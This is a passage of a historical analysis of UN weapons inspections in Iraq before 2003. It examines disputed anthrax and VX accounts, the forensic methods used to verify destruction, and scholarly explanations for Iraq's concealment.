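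Some of UNMOVIC's requests were specific. On Scud missiles, it wanted two reports that the commander of the missile force had written in 1991, two inventory diaries from the period when Iraq said it had destroyed its missile fuel, and a 50-tonne trailer that Iraq said had been stolen. Iraq replied that it did not have the diaries. Many other requests asked Iraq to hand over any remaining stock or provide "credible evidence" that none remained, without defining what would make evidence credible. UNMOVIC conceded that it was usually easy to describe an issue precisely but often hard to list every way Iraq might resolve it. The requirements Iraq had to meet were therefore less fixed than the Council had wanted.

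The clusters differed greatly in importance. One concerned BZ, a drug that causes hallucinations. UNMOVIC had no sign that Iraq had ever made more than laboratory quantities, and it asked only for more information about the compounds Iraq had studied. Another concerned botulinum toxin. Iraq said it had made about 19,000 litres, and UNSCOM thought that Iraq could have made at least twice as much, but UNMOVIC judged that any toxin left from 1991 would no longer be active.

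UNMOVIC kept the botulinum question open partly because of anthrax. Iraq produced both in the same fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria multiply, so making more of one left less time to make the other. If Iraq had overstated its botulinum production, it would have had more capacity for anthrax than its declaration implied, so an error in the botulinum account could raise suspicions about anthrax.

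UNMOVIC expected that some clusters might never be resolved, but thought long-term monitoring could partly make up for this. It also noted that the method did not work for the years after 1998. Iraq declared that it had made no banned items in that period, so inspectors had no stocks or production figures to start from.

### Ten thousand litres of anthrax

UNMOVIC had evidence against Iraq's account in only a few clusters. One of these concerned anthrax, a disease caused by a bacterium that forms durable spores. Without treatment, it may kill 90 per cent or more of the people who inhale the spores.

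Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres of anthrax, 20 of them in 1989 at Al Salman, a research site, and the rest in 1990 at Al Hakam, its main biological weapons factory. It said it had filled 50 bombs and five missile warheads, which left about 3,400 litres. According to Iraq, this remainder stayed at Al Hakam during the Gulf War, and staff destroyed it there in July and August 1991.

UNSCOM had compared the production figure with what Iraq could have made. It estimated that Iraq's fermenters could have produced between 22,000 and 39,000 litres, and that the growth media missing from Iraq's accounts would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000 litres. These are estimates of capacity, and Iraq's failure to account for the media did not necessarily mean it had used them.

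Estimates based on missing ingredients can also be too low. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that Iraqi scientists had developed a growth medium from dairy and corn waste, which inspectors could not have tracked. After the war, Al Hakam used the medium to grow an insect-killing relative of the anthrax bacterium. The group found no direct evidence that anyone used it to grow anthrax, but an anthrax expert thought it would very probably have worked.

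UNMOVIC went beyond these ranges and argued for a particular quantity. It accepted Iraq's figure for 1990 because an Al Hakam annual report that UNSCOM had judged credible supported it. But UNMOVIC had what it called "credible information" that Iraq's total stock of biological agent at the time of the Gulf War was 7,000 litres larger than declared.

UNMOVIC thought the extra agent was most likely all anthrax. Iraq had made only 170 litres of anthrax by August 1990, compared with 14,000 litres of botulinum toxin, but anthrax then became a priority. Iraq was also converting aircraft fuel tanks into sprayers, which UNMOVIC believed were for anthrax. The twelve planned tanks would have needed more than 24,000 litres, about seven times what Iraq said it had left.

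UNMOVIC then worked out where the 7,000 litres could have come from. UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax in two fermenters and a storage tank at a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al Daura, where Iraq denied having made any. The Al Hakam report indicated that the plant had not made anthrax in 1990, so UNMOVIC settled on the first two weeks of January 1991, just before the bombing began, as the production period. A senior scientist from the plant said that the fermenters had been running then but could not say what was in them.

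According to UNMOVIC, the fermenters at the two plants could have made about 7,000 litres of anthrax in those two weeks. Making that much would have used about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq had reported 167 kilograms lost or stolen. The two amounts are strikingly close, given that the fermenter capacity and the missing yeast extract are separate pieces of evidence. But this evidence shows only that Iraq could have made the extra anthrax. UNMOVIC based its view that Iraq had made that much mainly on information it did not disclose, so outsiders could not check it.

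UNMOVIC also disbelieved Iraq's claim that the anthrax had stayed at Al Hakam during the war. Iraq had ordered its weapons sites to move dangerous materials out by 15 January, and Al Hakam had sent away equipment and growth media. Leaving the anthrax behind would have been odd, because it was hard to replace and bombing the site might have spread contamination as far as Baghdad. Again citing credible information, UNMOVIC estimated that Iraq had stored about 21,000 litres of biological agent away from Al Hakam, about half of it anthrax.

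This is where the figure of 10,000 litres came from. It is close to the sum of the 3,400 litres that Iraq said it had left and the 7,000 that it had allegedly concealed. The agreement is less reassuring because it is unclear whether the two estimates came from different sources.

Finally, UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq would have brought the anthrax back to Al Hakam in July 1991 to destroy it. UN inspectors were already in the country, staff at Al Hakam were busy removing signs of the weapons programme, and a biological inspection team could have arrived at any time. UNMOVIC therefore thought it "highly probable" that the destruction Iraq described had never happened. This led it to a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which "may still exist". Spores in liquid might have survived if stored properly, and dried spores would have kept indefinitely.

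The last part of this argument is the weakest. UNSCOM had found live anthrax at the disposal site that Iraq named, which suggests that Iraq dumped at least some there. Even if Iraq did not destroy the rest at Al Hakam that summer, it could have done so elsewhere or at another time. UNMOVIC partly recognised this, because it asked Iraq for proof if it had destroyed the anthrax later than it claimed. But without such proof, UNMOVIC presumed that the anthrax had survived.

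### What Rihab Taha told her interrogators

Rihab Taha, a microbiologist, had led Iraq's work on bacterial weapons and run Al Hakam. After the invasion she told the Iraq Survey Group that in April 1991 her staff had taken some of the anthrax and botulinum toxin from Al Hakam to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, west of Baghdad. They were supposed to bring it back for disposal, but instead they neutralised it with chemicals and dumped it at Radwaniyah, within sight of one of Saddam's main palaces and among barracks of the Special Republican Guard.

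Iraq never declared any of this. The Iraq Survey Group reported that members of the programme were too frightened to tell the government what they had dumped so close to the palace. According to Fox News (2005), Rod Barton, an Australian microbiologist and former UN inspector who took part in the interrogations, dated the disposal to July 1991, when the order came to destroy all biological agents at once.

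The officials also gave the Iraq Survey Group a more bureaucratic reason for their silence, saying that changing the story would complicate matters with the UN and would not affect the material balance. If Iraq had declared that it had made another 7,000 litres of anthrax and destroyed another 7,000, the remainder would indeed have stayed the same. But inspectors subtract only destruction they can verify. Because Iraq concealed the site, they could not look for traces there and so could not subtract that anthrax.

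The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex to its final report, supports much of what UNMOVIC had suspected about production. Iraq probably failed to declare thousands of litres of anthrax. It had declared about 550 kilograms of peptone, a growth medium, lost, but one person from the programme said that Iraq had used it to make undeclared anthrax. Another said that production at Al Hakam had continued until the day before the war and that the vaccine plant had also made anthrax. A manager at the vaccine plant remembered smelling peptone from a closed-off section two or three times a week. The group repeatedly tried and failed to confirm these accounts with other officials.

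So UNMOVIC was right that Iraq's account was false. Iraq had very probably made more anthrax than it admitted, had made some of it at a plant where it denied making any, and had moved some of it away from Al Hakam. UNMOVIC was also right that some of this anthrax never went back to Al Hakam for destruction.

UNMOVIC's mistake was to treat the false story as a strong reason to believe that the anthrax still existed. "We knew there was a lie," Barton told Fox News, "but we jumped to the wrong conclusions." A lie about destruction is evidence of a hidden stock only if people without one would have been less likely to tell it, and Taha's staff had a strong motive to lie about anthrax they had already destroyed. UNMOVIC also went too far in doubting that any destruction took place at Al Hakam. The Iraq Survey Group heard that staff had neutralised anthrax there in the summer of 1991 and poured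 it on the ground.

Powell had drawn the same inference before the Security Council in February 2003. According to Fox News, he warned of "tens of thousands of teaspoons" of anthrax still in Iraq and said of the discrepancy in Iraq's account, "This is evidence, not conjecture." The discrepancy was good evidence that Iraq had lied about what it had made before 1991, but much weaker evidence about what it still had twelve years later.

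Taha's account left some questions about the missing anthrax open. The Iraq Survey Group did not report how many litres went into the ground at Radwaniyah. UNMOVIC called her disclosure perhaps the most significant new information on biological weapons, but suggested testing the site to corroborate it. The Washington Times (2005) therefore went too far in writing that the mystery "appears to have been resolved".

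The Iraq Survey Group heard that Iraqi staff had dumped tanks of other anthrax in the desert near An Nibai and destroyed three more at the Al Aziziyah firing range. The range officer's log recorded only two, so one of the men involved believed the third tank was still there. Bilal, however, said diggers had found parts of it in 2003. Nobody could say what had happened to the contents of a 2,200-litre tank that had stayed at Al Hakam through the war.

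The Iraq Survey Group concluded that there was "only a very small chance" that Iraq had kept any of the undeclared anthrax until 2003, because it found no anthrax and heard plausible accounts of its disposal. Even with Iraq under occupation and its scientists in custody, the group could not reconcile the quantities or document that Iraq had destroyed all of the anthrax.

### VX

The gap between what Iraq declared and what inspectors thought possible was even wider for the nerve agent VX. UNMOVIC records that until 1995 Iraq admitted to making only laboratory quantities. Iraq raised this to 0.26 tonnes in March 1995 and later settled on 3.9 tonnes. It said it had made 2.4 tonnes in five trial runs between late 1987 and May 1988, and 1.5 tonnes in 1990. According to Iraq, all of it had spoiled quickly, and staff had destroyed the earlier batches in 1988 and the last one in the summer of 1991.

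Documents showed that the earlier figure was roughly right. Iraq had almost no documents for 1990, and to explain why, it provided handwritten notes recording oral orders to destroy any evidence of VX. It also provided inventories from December 1990 and early January 1991, none of which listed any VX. But by its own account Iraq still had the 1.5 tonnes at that time, so the inventories could not show that it had no more.

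In February 1998 experts convened by UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had the capacity to make significant quantities of VX before the Gulf War, perhaps 50 to 100 tonnes, of uncertain quality. The upper end of that estimate is about 26 times what Iraq declared. The estimate still stood in 2003, partly because UNMOVIC could not reconcile the figures for any of the four main ingredients. For one of them, thionyl chloride, UNSCOM had destroyed more than Iraq said was available. Either somebody had miscounted or Iraq had obtained more than it declared. Similar errors could have inflated the missing quantities that were suspected of being hidden stocks.

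UNMOVIC was less worried about the total amount of VX than about its quality. Iraq's simpler production method produced VX that had to be used within about one to eight weeks. A more complicated method produced purer VX that might still have been dangerous in 2003 if Iraq had stabilised it. However, UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made significant quantities that way before the war.

In February 2003 Iraq proposed measuring how much VX it had poured away. UNMOVIC answered that the issue was whether the 1990 batch could have been stored, not whether Iraq had dumped 1.5 tonnes, so even a perfect measurement would have left the VX question unresolved. UNMOVIC also wanted credible evidence that Iraq had made no more than two batches between mid-1988 and the 1991 Gulf War, which was very hard to provide once the production records were gone.

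The physical evidence was mixed. In 1998 an analysis of warhead fragments from the secret destruction found traces of decayed VX and of a chemical used to stabilise it. Iraq, which said it had never put VX in missiles, disputed the result. In a second round of tests, two laboratories found no trace of nerve agent, while a third found a substance that might have come from a nerve agent or, according to some experts, from a detergent.

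UNMOVIC reasoned that it "would have made no sense" for Iraq to hide a failed programme that it had no wish to revive. This was largely right about Iraq's motives in 1991, when its leaders concealed the VX work so that they could restart the programmes later. But Iraq could preserve its ability to make weapons without keeping the weapons themselves. The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had made any since. Searchers found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. They could not examine every ammunition depot in the country, so they concentrated on the sites most likely to have held chemical weapons.

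## Proving destruction without records

Iraq said it had kept no records of its secret destruction of weapons in 1991, so inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened from wreckage, soil samples, old aerial photographs and participants' memories. In its early years UNSCOM had often accepted Iraq's declarations at face value, but documents that Iraq handed over in 1995 forced it to revise favourable conclusions it had already given the Security Council. UNSCOM (1999) explained that it then insisted on verifiable evidence and took on forensic work that nobody had originally intended it to do.

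Such evidence can show that Iraq destroyed weapons at a place it named, but it may not show how many. A charred casing, for example, proves that somebody blew up one bomb. To subtract 157 bombs from a material balance, inspectors need parts from 157 different bombs or another reliable way to estimate the number.

### Wreckage and chemical traces

Wreckage is most useful when every weapon contains exactly one of some part that survives an explosion, because inspectors can count those parts and know that Iraq destroyed at least that many weapons. They cannot do this if Iraq melted the parts down or blew them to pieces. Turbo-pumps, for example, feed fuel to a missile engine. Iraq said it had imported 35 of them, used 14 in tests and destroyed the rest in July 1991. According to UNMOVIC, the destruction was so thorough that UNSCOM could not fully account for the pumps. UNSCOM also had documents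 showing that two of them reached Iraq six months after the date Iraq gave for testing them.

People can also move wreckage. Iraq admitted adding nose cones to a site where it said it had destroyed missile warheads, so that UNSCOM would find the number Iraq had declared. Those cones may well have come from warheads that Iraq really had destroyed elsewhere. But once inspectors know that someone has altered a site, they have to ask how every piece got there.

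Metal fragments also do not show when a weapon was blown up. UNSCOM found no remains of biological warheads until after Iraq admitted in 1995 to running a biological weapons programme. UNMOVIC thought Iraq might have destroyed the warheads only then, four years later than it claimed. An Iraqi minister promised in July 1998 to investigate, but had produced no findings by the time the inspectors left that December.

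Chemical traces can show what a weapon or the ground once contained. UNSCOM found a breakdown product of the nerve agent VX, and a chemical used to stabilise it, at the places where Iraq said it had poured VX away. Shortly before the invasion, the British academic Glen Rangwala (2003) pointed out that this fitted Iraq's account, although UNSCOM had been unable to make "a quantified assessment" and so could not confirm that Iraq had dumped all 1.5 tonnes.

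The stabiliser had spread so widely and so deep that UNMOVIC thought Iraq must have used far more than the few grams it had declared. The samples therefore supported Iraq's claim that it had dumped VX but cast doubt on its claim that it had barely tried to stabilise it. Soil samples can sometimes give a rough idea of quantity. A few grams cannot contaminate a large area, so inspectors can reject a very low figure even when they cannot tell whether one tonne or two was dumped.

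### Aerial photographs at Nibai and Bismayah

UNSCOM could check some of the dates Iraq gave against aerial photographs from 1991. Butler showed the Council two examples in his June 1998 briefing, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) put online.

The first concerned 15 special warheads. Iraq declared that they had arrived at Nibai, in the desert, at ten in the evening on 8 July 1991 and that it had destroyed them there the next day, and it produced a document to support this. UNSCOM had a photograph from 9 July that showed neither warheads nor the marks of an explosion. If Iraq's account was true, a photograph taken at any hour that day should have shown one or the other.

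Iraq said it had destroyed missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991. Iraqi officials took UNSCOM's experts to the area, and the experts marked the spots with crosses large enough to see from the air. Iraq had thus committed itself to exact locations before UNSCOM checked its older photographs, which showed that nothing had happened at those spots at the stated time. Iraq then changed the date to October 1991. Butler said Iraq had coached its witnesses for six years, until August 1997, to support the false date.

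The photographs proved that Iraq had given false dates, but not that it still had the weapons. UNSCOM eventually found remains of nearly all the special warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. The dates still mattered because a launcher that survived until October could have fired a hidden missile in August. UNMOVIC reasoned similarly about Nibai, where the wreckage also indicated that Iraq had not destroyed all 15 warheads at once. If Iraq had kept some warheads longer, it would logically have kept some missiles and fuel to go with them.

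UNSCOM tried to settle the matter by tracing the warheads back to where Iraq had hidden them, since the time they left the hiding place should match the time they reached Nibai. It found that Iraq had given false locations. In December 1998 Iraq pointed out new locations, which UNSCOM inspected, but it had to leave the country before it could finish discussing them.

Another photograph raised doubts about Iraq's account of its R-400 bombs. Iraq said it had stored the biological version at only two places and destroyed every bomb by August 1991. The photograph showed some of these bombs at a third place, Al Walid air base, in October 1991. UNMOVIC could tell from this that part of Iraq's account was wrong, but not what had happened to the bombs afterwards.

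### Digging up the R-400 bombs

Iraq made its most serious attempt to produce physical evidence in February 2003, at the Al Aziziyah firing range. It had declared that it blew up 157 biological R-400 bombs there in 1991. UNSCOM had dug at the range in 1997 and found three intact ones and fragments of about 20 more, but stopped because unexploded munitions made the work dangerous. Iraq now reopened the site and invited UNMOVIC to watch.

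By 25 February Iraq had reported two complete bombs and the remains of what it said were 118 others. In early March Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's adviser, told reporters the count was "not quite 157, but we are nearing it", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. UNMOVIC's *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions* (2004) gives a lower count of 104, made up of eight intact bombs and components of 96 more. With the 24 that UNSCOM had found, the total came to 128, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). That is about four fifths of the number Iraq had declared.

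When UNMOVIC finished its working document on 6 March, it could not yet confirm what the bombs had held. Laboratory tests later found fragments of anthrax DNA in liquid from two of the intact bombs, and the chemicals Iraq had used to neutralise the agent. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003), published that November, adds that the anthrax was the strain Iraq had declared. It was indistinguishable from anthrax in soil that UNSCOM had collected in 1996 at Al Hakam, where Iraq said it had dumped its bulk agent.

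These results are strong evidence that Iraq filled bombs with anthrax, treated the contents and buried the bombs at the place it had named. Anyone faking the site would have needed the right strain, the right chemicals and a large supply of broken bombs. But the match in strain doesn't show how much anthrax Iraq dumped at Al Hakam.

Even before the dig ended, UNMOVIC thought the results were unlikely to settle the R-400 question. Each bomb had one base plate, so diggers could count bombs by counting plates, and they had recovered 94 plates by 3 March. But the plates from biological bombs were indistinguishable from those on the chemical version, and perhaps from those on the imported conventional bomb that Iraq had copied. A black stripe or an epoxy coating on a fragment pointed to a biological bomb, but only some fragments had either.

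It was also unclear how many R-400s Iraq had made. Between 1992 and 1998 Iraq raised its declared total for all types from 1,200 to 1,550, and UNSCOM could not account for at least 300 to 350 of them. Finding all 157 bombs at Al Aziziyah would not have shown that Iraq had made no others. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council on 7 March that the dig might, in the best case, establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed at that site. Iraq would then have to show separately how many it had produced.

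More digging might not have closed the gap at the site either. If Bilal's post-war figure of 133 or 134 bombs is right, the diggers could have found at most six more, and Iraq would still have been more than 20 short of the number it had declared.

### Measuring anthrax and VX in the ground

When Blix visited Baghdad on 8 and 9 February, Iraq proposed using scientific methods to measure the anthrax and VX it had poured away in 1991, along with "Iraqi choline", one of the main ingredients of VX.

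The difficulty is in working out from soil samples how many litres were poured out. Inspectors would have to measure the concentration of spores or chemicals in many samples, estimate how much soil was contaminated, and multiply the two. They would then have to correct for whatever had decayed or washed away over twelve years, which could affect the estimate more than anything else. Suppose the samples implied that ten litres' worth of detectable spores remained. If one spore in a hundred had survived, Iraq had poured out 1,000 litres, but if only one in a thousand had, it had poured out 10,000. The inspectors would also need to know how concentrated the liquid had been, since a small amount of thick suspension can leave as many spores as a large amount of thin one.

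UNMOVIC doubted from the start that the idea would work. Its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), completed on 28 February, said its experts were "not very hopeful that these methods will bring meaningful results". A week later UNMOVIC expressed concern that nobody could measure the VX with a reasonable margin of error. An accurate figure for the choline would not have been enough, because large amounts of the two chemicals from which Iraq made it were also missing. Blix told the Council that even if the technology could quantify the dumped anthrax, the results "would still be open to interpretation" and inspectors would still have to establish how much Iraq had produced.

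Iraq went ahead anyway and gave UNMOVIC initial findings before the inspectors left. UNMOVIC's report at the end of May, quoted in Dawn, concluded that the data did not establish the total amount of anthrax Iraq had made and destroyed.

### The people who took part

In February Iraq also gave UNMOVIC lists of people who had taken part in the secret destruction. Witnesses can tell inspectors where trucks went, what soldiers did with the contents of a tank, who gave the orders and where to dig. They are less reliable on quantities, particularly after twelve years. After Bismayah, UNMOVIC also could not take agreement between Iraqi witnesses as a sign that they were telling the truth.

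Blix also told the Council that if Iraq had such detailed information about who took part, "surely there must also remain records" of the quantities. This was a reasonable suspicion about a government with a highly developed bureaucracy, and Iraq had recently told UNMOVIC that a new commission had found some documents on the destruction. But the lists do not imply that records of the quantities remained, because a ministry can compile names from people's memories of their colleagues but cannot recover quantities that nobody wrote down.

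The inspectors wanted to question these people in private, as Resolution 1441 allowed. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reported early in 2003 that UNMOVIC had asked 13 people and interviewed none, because they insisted on having a witness present. On 20 January Iraq promised to encourage people to accept. Three who had refused changed their minds just before Blix's February visit. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. When inspections ended, it had held 14 of the 54 private interviews it had requested.

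One of these interviews, with a senior scientist, lasted about four hours, according to UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews*, and another was with a man who had helped destroy ingredients for chemical weapons. But privacy was hard to guarantee inside Iraq, where interviewees remained within the government's reach even after the official minder left the room, so Blix planned to ask for interviews abroad. In his last briefing, on 5 June, he said that the regime had "cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews" (Blix, 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*).

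UNMOVIC questioned only a handful of the people on Iraq's lists. It had not yet reached those who had helped destroy the anthrax, who were probably the most important witnesses. It is doubtful that they would have told the truth, since some of them were hiding the dumping at Radwaniyah even from their own government.

### Destroying the Al Samoud 2 missiles

While inspectors argued over what had happened in 1991, they also supervised the destruction of existing weapons. Iraq had declared a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, which had flown further than the permitted 150 kilometres in several tests. Iraq maintained that the missile was legal, but experts from six countries met in New York on 10 and 11 February and concluded that every version could exceed the limit. On 21 February, UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March.

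Iraq complied with the inspectors' order to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles. It had destroyed 16 by 3 March, according to UN News (2003), and 34 by 7 March. Blix told the Council that day, "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," and called the destruction the first substantial disarmament since the middle of the 1990s. The total reached 72, including 50 of the 75 missiles that Iraq had deployed, but half the declared warheads and 98 per cent of the engines were still intact when the inspectors left.

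These missiles presented none of the problems of the 1991 weapons. Iraq had declared them, inspectors had tagged them, and each one came off the list as UNMOVIC watched Iraq destroy it. Under pressure, Iraq gave up missiles it wanted to keep, but inspectors had already seen them, so their destruction revealed little about the older weapons or about what Iraq would do with any weapon inspectors had not seen.

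### Blix's estimate of 7 March

Blix told the Council that Iraq had been taking more initiatives since the end of January, after "a period of somewhat reluctant cooperation". He was willing to call these steps active, or even "proactive", but he said that, three to four months after Resolution 1441, they could not count as the "immediate" cooperation it demanded. Their value depended on how many open questions they settled, which was not yet clear.

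On 25 February, Iraq offered UNMOVIC metal fragments that it said came from missile engines it had built itself. It had refused to give the same fragments to UNSCOM because UNSCOM wanted laboratories outside Iraq to analyse them. UNMOVIC found it hard to understand why Iraq had not started many of the measures it was now taking earlier, since they might already have produced results.

Blix then estimated that resolving the key remaining disarmament tasks "would not take years, nor weeks, but months", even with a proactive Iraq under continued outside pressure. Inspectors had to verify sites and items, analyse documents, interview people and draw conclusions.

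The estimate covered only the "key" tasks, which UNMOVIC still had to select from its 29 clusters of open questions and submit to the Council later that month. Blix also assumed that the pressure on Iraq would continue, and he had suggested earlier in the briefing that this pressure might explain why inspectors were getting such good access. Extending inspections by a few months might therefore have meant keeping up the threat of war for that long.

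### What more time could have settled

UNMOVIC suspended its work on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day. Since November its inspectors had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that nobody had inspected before. They arrived without notice and saw no convincing sign that Iraq knew they were coming. By the end of February they had collected more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results so far were consistent with Iraq's declarations. They had found 14 empty chemical warheads for rockets, and Iraq had declared another four. Apart from the Al Samoud 2, they had found no significant quantity of banned items and no evidence that Iraq had restarted its programmes.

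These results were evidence about what Iraq had in 2003 but did little to clarify how much it had destroyed in 1991. Blix acknowledged in June that the list of unaccounted-for items was no shorter than before.

Some of the unfinished work needed only time. Iraq had been destroying more than four Al Samoud 2 missiles a day, so destroying the 25 still deployed would have taken about another week. Inspectors could have questioned the anthrax workers and reviewed Iraq's new explanation that 550 missing mustard gas shells were the result of approximations in its own accounts. The Council would have received the laboratory results on the R-400 bombs while inspections were still under way, and those results would have made Iraq's account of where and how it destroyed the bombs more credible.

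A few more months are much less likely to have settled the quantities. Interpreting the bomb count required knowing how many bombs Iraq had made, and interpreting the soil measurements required knowing how much material had decayed. Both also required production records that Iraq said it no longer had. In April 2003 the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American think tank, suggested that the inspectors' methods might never have resolved some of these uncertainties and that other confidence-building measures were needed. Blix saw a partial substitute in the long-term monitoring that was to follow disarmament, which could give warning if Iraq tried to revive a programme.

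In June Blix hoped that witnesses who no longer feared the regime would make it possible to establish the truth. The Iraq Survey Group questioned many of them but could not reconcile the anthrax figures.

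## Why Iraq did not tell inspectors all it knew

Iraq failed to convince the inspectors partly because records were missing and partly because it withheld things it knew. In 2002 it cut the table of growth media out of a document, and Rihab Taha's staff never revealed where they had dumped anthrax. After the invasion, American investigators questioned Saddam and his ministers, and scholars later studied recordings of his private meetings. They have proposed four main explanations: Iraqi officials were protecting future weapons programmes, hiding earlier lies, preserving their chances of sanctions relief, or trying to ensure the regime's survival.

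### Keeping the ability to rebuild

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons programmes afterwards. He had to cooperate enough to win relief but hide enough to keep that ability, and the group judged that Iraq "never got the balance right". This conclusion fits Iraq's behaviour in 1991, when it destroyed weapons but hid technical documents and production equipment.

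The evidence about Saddam's intentions comes mostly from officials in American custody. His secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, wrote that Saddam told scientists in 1991 to "preserve plans in their minds". Two scientists remembered Hussein Kamel telling a large audience in 1993 that the weapons programmes would resume and expand once the inspectors left. Tariq Aziz thought Iraq could have had banned weapons again within two years of the end of sanctions.

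Other witnesses were less definite. Jafar D. Jafar, a former science adviser, expected the programmes to resume but never heard Saddam say so explicitly, and knew of no preparation except keeping scientists in the country. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who later ran the weapons industries, wrote that Saddam had told officials Iraq did not intend to resume the programmes if the Security Council kept its promises, including one to work towards a Middle East free of such weapons.

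Even if Saddam did mean to rebuild his weapons programs, that explains only some of the secrecy. He would have had good reason to hide blueprints, suppliers and the names of scientists, but much less reason to hide proof that Iraq had destroyed its old weapons, since that proof could have ended sanctions sooner.

The group thought Saddam also left the destruction in doubt because he wanted Iran to stay unsure whether he still had chemical weapons. He believed these weapons had stopped Iran from overrunning Iraq in the 1980s. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) quotes the group's view that the UN's inconclusive findings "gave pause to Iran". If so, convincing the inspectors would have weakened this deterrent. The committee, which oversees US intelligence agencies, accepted this explanation.

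There is little direct evidence for such a bluff. According to the committee, CIA analysts who re-examined the question found no sign of a concerted effort to keep up the illusion for Iraq's neighbours, only a general sense of "the need to project power and military might". Between 1998 and 2003, Iraqi leaders had also come to see Iran as a more distant danger because Iranian forces were unready and demoralised. Iraq spent those years declaring that it had no banned weapons, which seems inconsistent with a bluff, although denials that nobody believed might have served the same purpose.

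Saddam misled his own generals. Until December 2002 he told them to leave the rest to him because he had "something in his hand", and according to Aziz many of them believed that Iraq had a hidden capability. When Saddam told them that it had none, morale fell rapidly. This shows that he found ambiguity useful inside his own army, but not that he kept evidence from inspectors to frighten Iran.

### The cheater's dilemma

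In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that, because Iraq had already lied about its past programmes, revealing more about them made the Council less likely to lift sanctions, while continuing to deny them also kept the sanctions in place.

Suppose a government that declared 100 bombs now admits that it made 150 and has destroyed them all. Its declaration is now complete, but inspectors have also learned that it is willing to leave out a third of its bombs, and they will ask whether the real number is 200. A government that had declared 150 at the start would not have this problem.

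Braut-Hegghammer argues that principal-agent problems made matters worse. These arise when the person giving an order cannot fully see or control what those carrying it out do. As Pauly (2025) summarises in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Iraq's fragmented bureaucracy struggled to coordinate, and subordinates feared that a new disclosure would anger an unpredictable Saddam even when he had authorised it.

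The Iraq Survey Group's interviews show why Iraqi scientists and officials were afraid. In 1996 the leadership made weapons scientists sign an agreement to turn over any documents they had at home, and those who did not could be executed. Huwaysh demanded similar statements in 1997, and his scientists gave up rooms full of papers. But in 1998 a court imprisoned an air force brigadier for five to ten years because inspectors had found a document that he had had more than an hour to hide. Scientists were supposed to give documents to Iraqi officials and not to the inspectors, so the orders did not formally conflict. In practice, an official with a box of old papers could be punished for keeping it or for letting the wrong person see it.

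Officials also kept secrets from one another. Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate dealt with the inspectors and was supposed to enforce the UN's rules inside Iraq, but the weapons industries regarded it as an obstacle and hid purchases from it. In 2001 Saddam asked Huwaysh whether he had any programmes "that I don't know about". Huwaysh said no and assumed Saddam was testing him, but a year later he began to wonder whether Saddam himself had hidden something. Perhaps nobody in the government knew enough to guarantee that a declaration was complete.

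This explanation works best for the years when Iraq's leaders were ordering people to cooperate. It does not explain the original concealment of 1991, which the leaders ordered themselves.

### No reward for compliance

Pauly puts more of the blame on the governments making the demands. A threat can change a government's behaviour only if that government believes that giving in will end the punishment. Pauly calls the difficulty of convincing it of this the "assurance dilemma". If sanctions were going to continue whatever Iraq did, an admission would gain it nothing and might give its enemies grounds for harsher treatment. Iraq therefore tended to admit only what it thought the UN already knew.

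In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained to advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the Americans had given nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". But he had just destroyed many of those weapons in secret and was still denying that others had ever existed, so Washington could hardly have rewarded him for giving them up.

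Iraq's later disappointments had less to do with its secrecy. In November 1993 it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, and hoped that sanctions would end at once, but they did not. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, planning to withdraw them in exchange for sanctions relief, but he backed down when the United States kept the other governments united.

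American officials said openly that compliance would not be enough. Besides opposing automatic sanctions relief, Madeleine Albright called in March 1997 for "a change in Iraq's government". In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it US policy to remove Saddam from power. Rolf Ekeus, the first head of UNSCOM, later said that his strategy had depended on a credible promise to lift sanctions, and that such a promise was "politically untenable for the American leadership". Pauly cites research by David Palkki and Shane Smith, which found that Saddam and his advisers were well aware of what American leaders were saying.

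Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998, before the Iraq Liberation Act, so the act cannot have caused that decision. Saddam had by then concluded that further concessions were useless. Shortly before suspending cooperation, he told advisers that Iraq had met 95 per cent of the demands in three years and that the last five per cent might take another ten. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said, seemingly worried that the advisers might suspect him of still hiding weapons.

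Until about 1996 Iraq had some reason to hope for relief from sanctions. Resolution 687 promised an end to the export embargo after disarmament, and France and Russia wanted to reward partial compliance. Pauly accepts that Saddam's advisers were still discussing how to get sanctions lifted before 1998, and that Saddam hid things in the first years partly to keep open the option of rebuilding. Pauly disagrees with the Iraq Survey Group about Iran because he found no new evidence in the Iraqi records of a bluff aimed at that country. He thinks Iraqi officials' fear of how the United States and the Council would react is enough to explain the concealment.

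### Openness as a danger to the regime

Inspections could also help Saddam's enemies overthrow him. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem mathematically. In the model, one state might arm itself, and another wants to be sure that it does not. The more the first state opens itself to inspection, the more likely the second is to detect secret arming.

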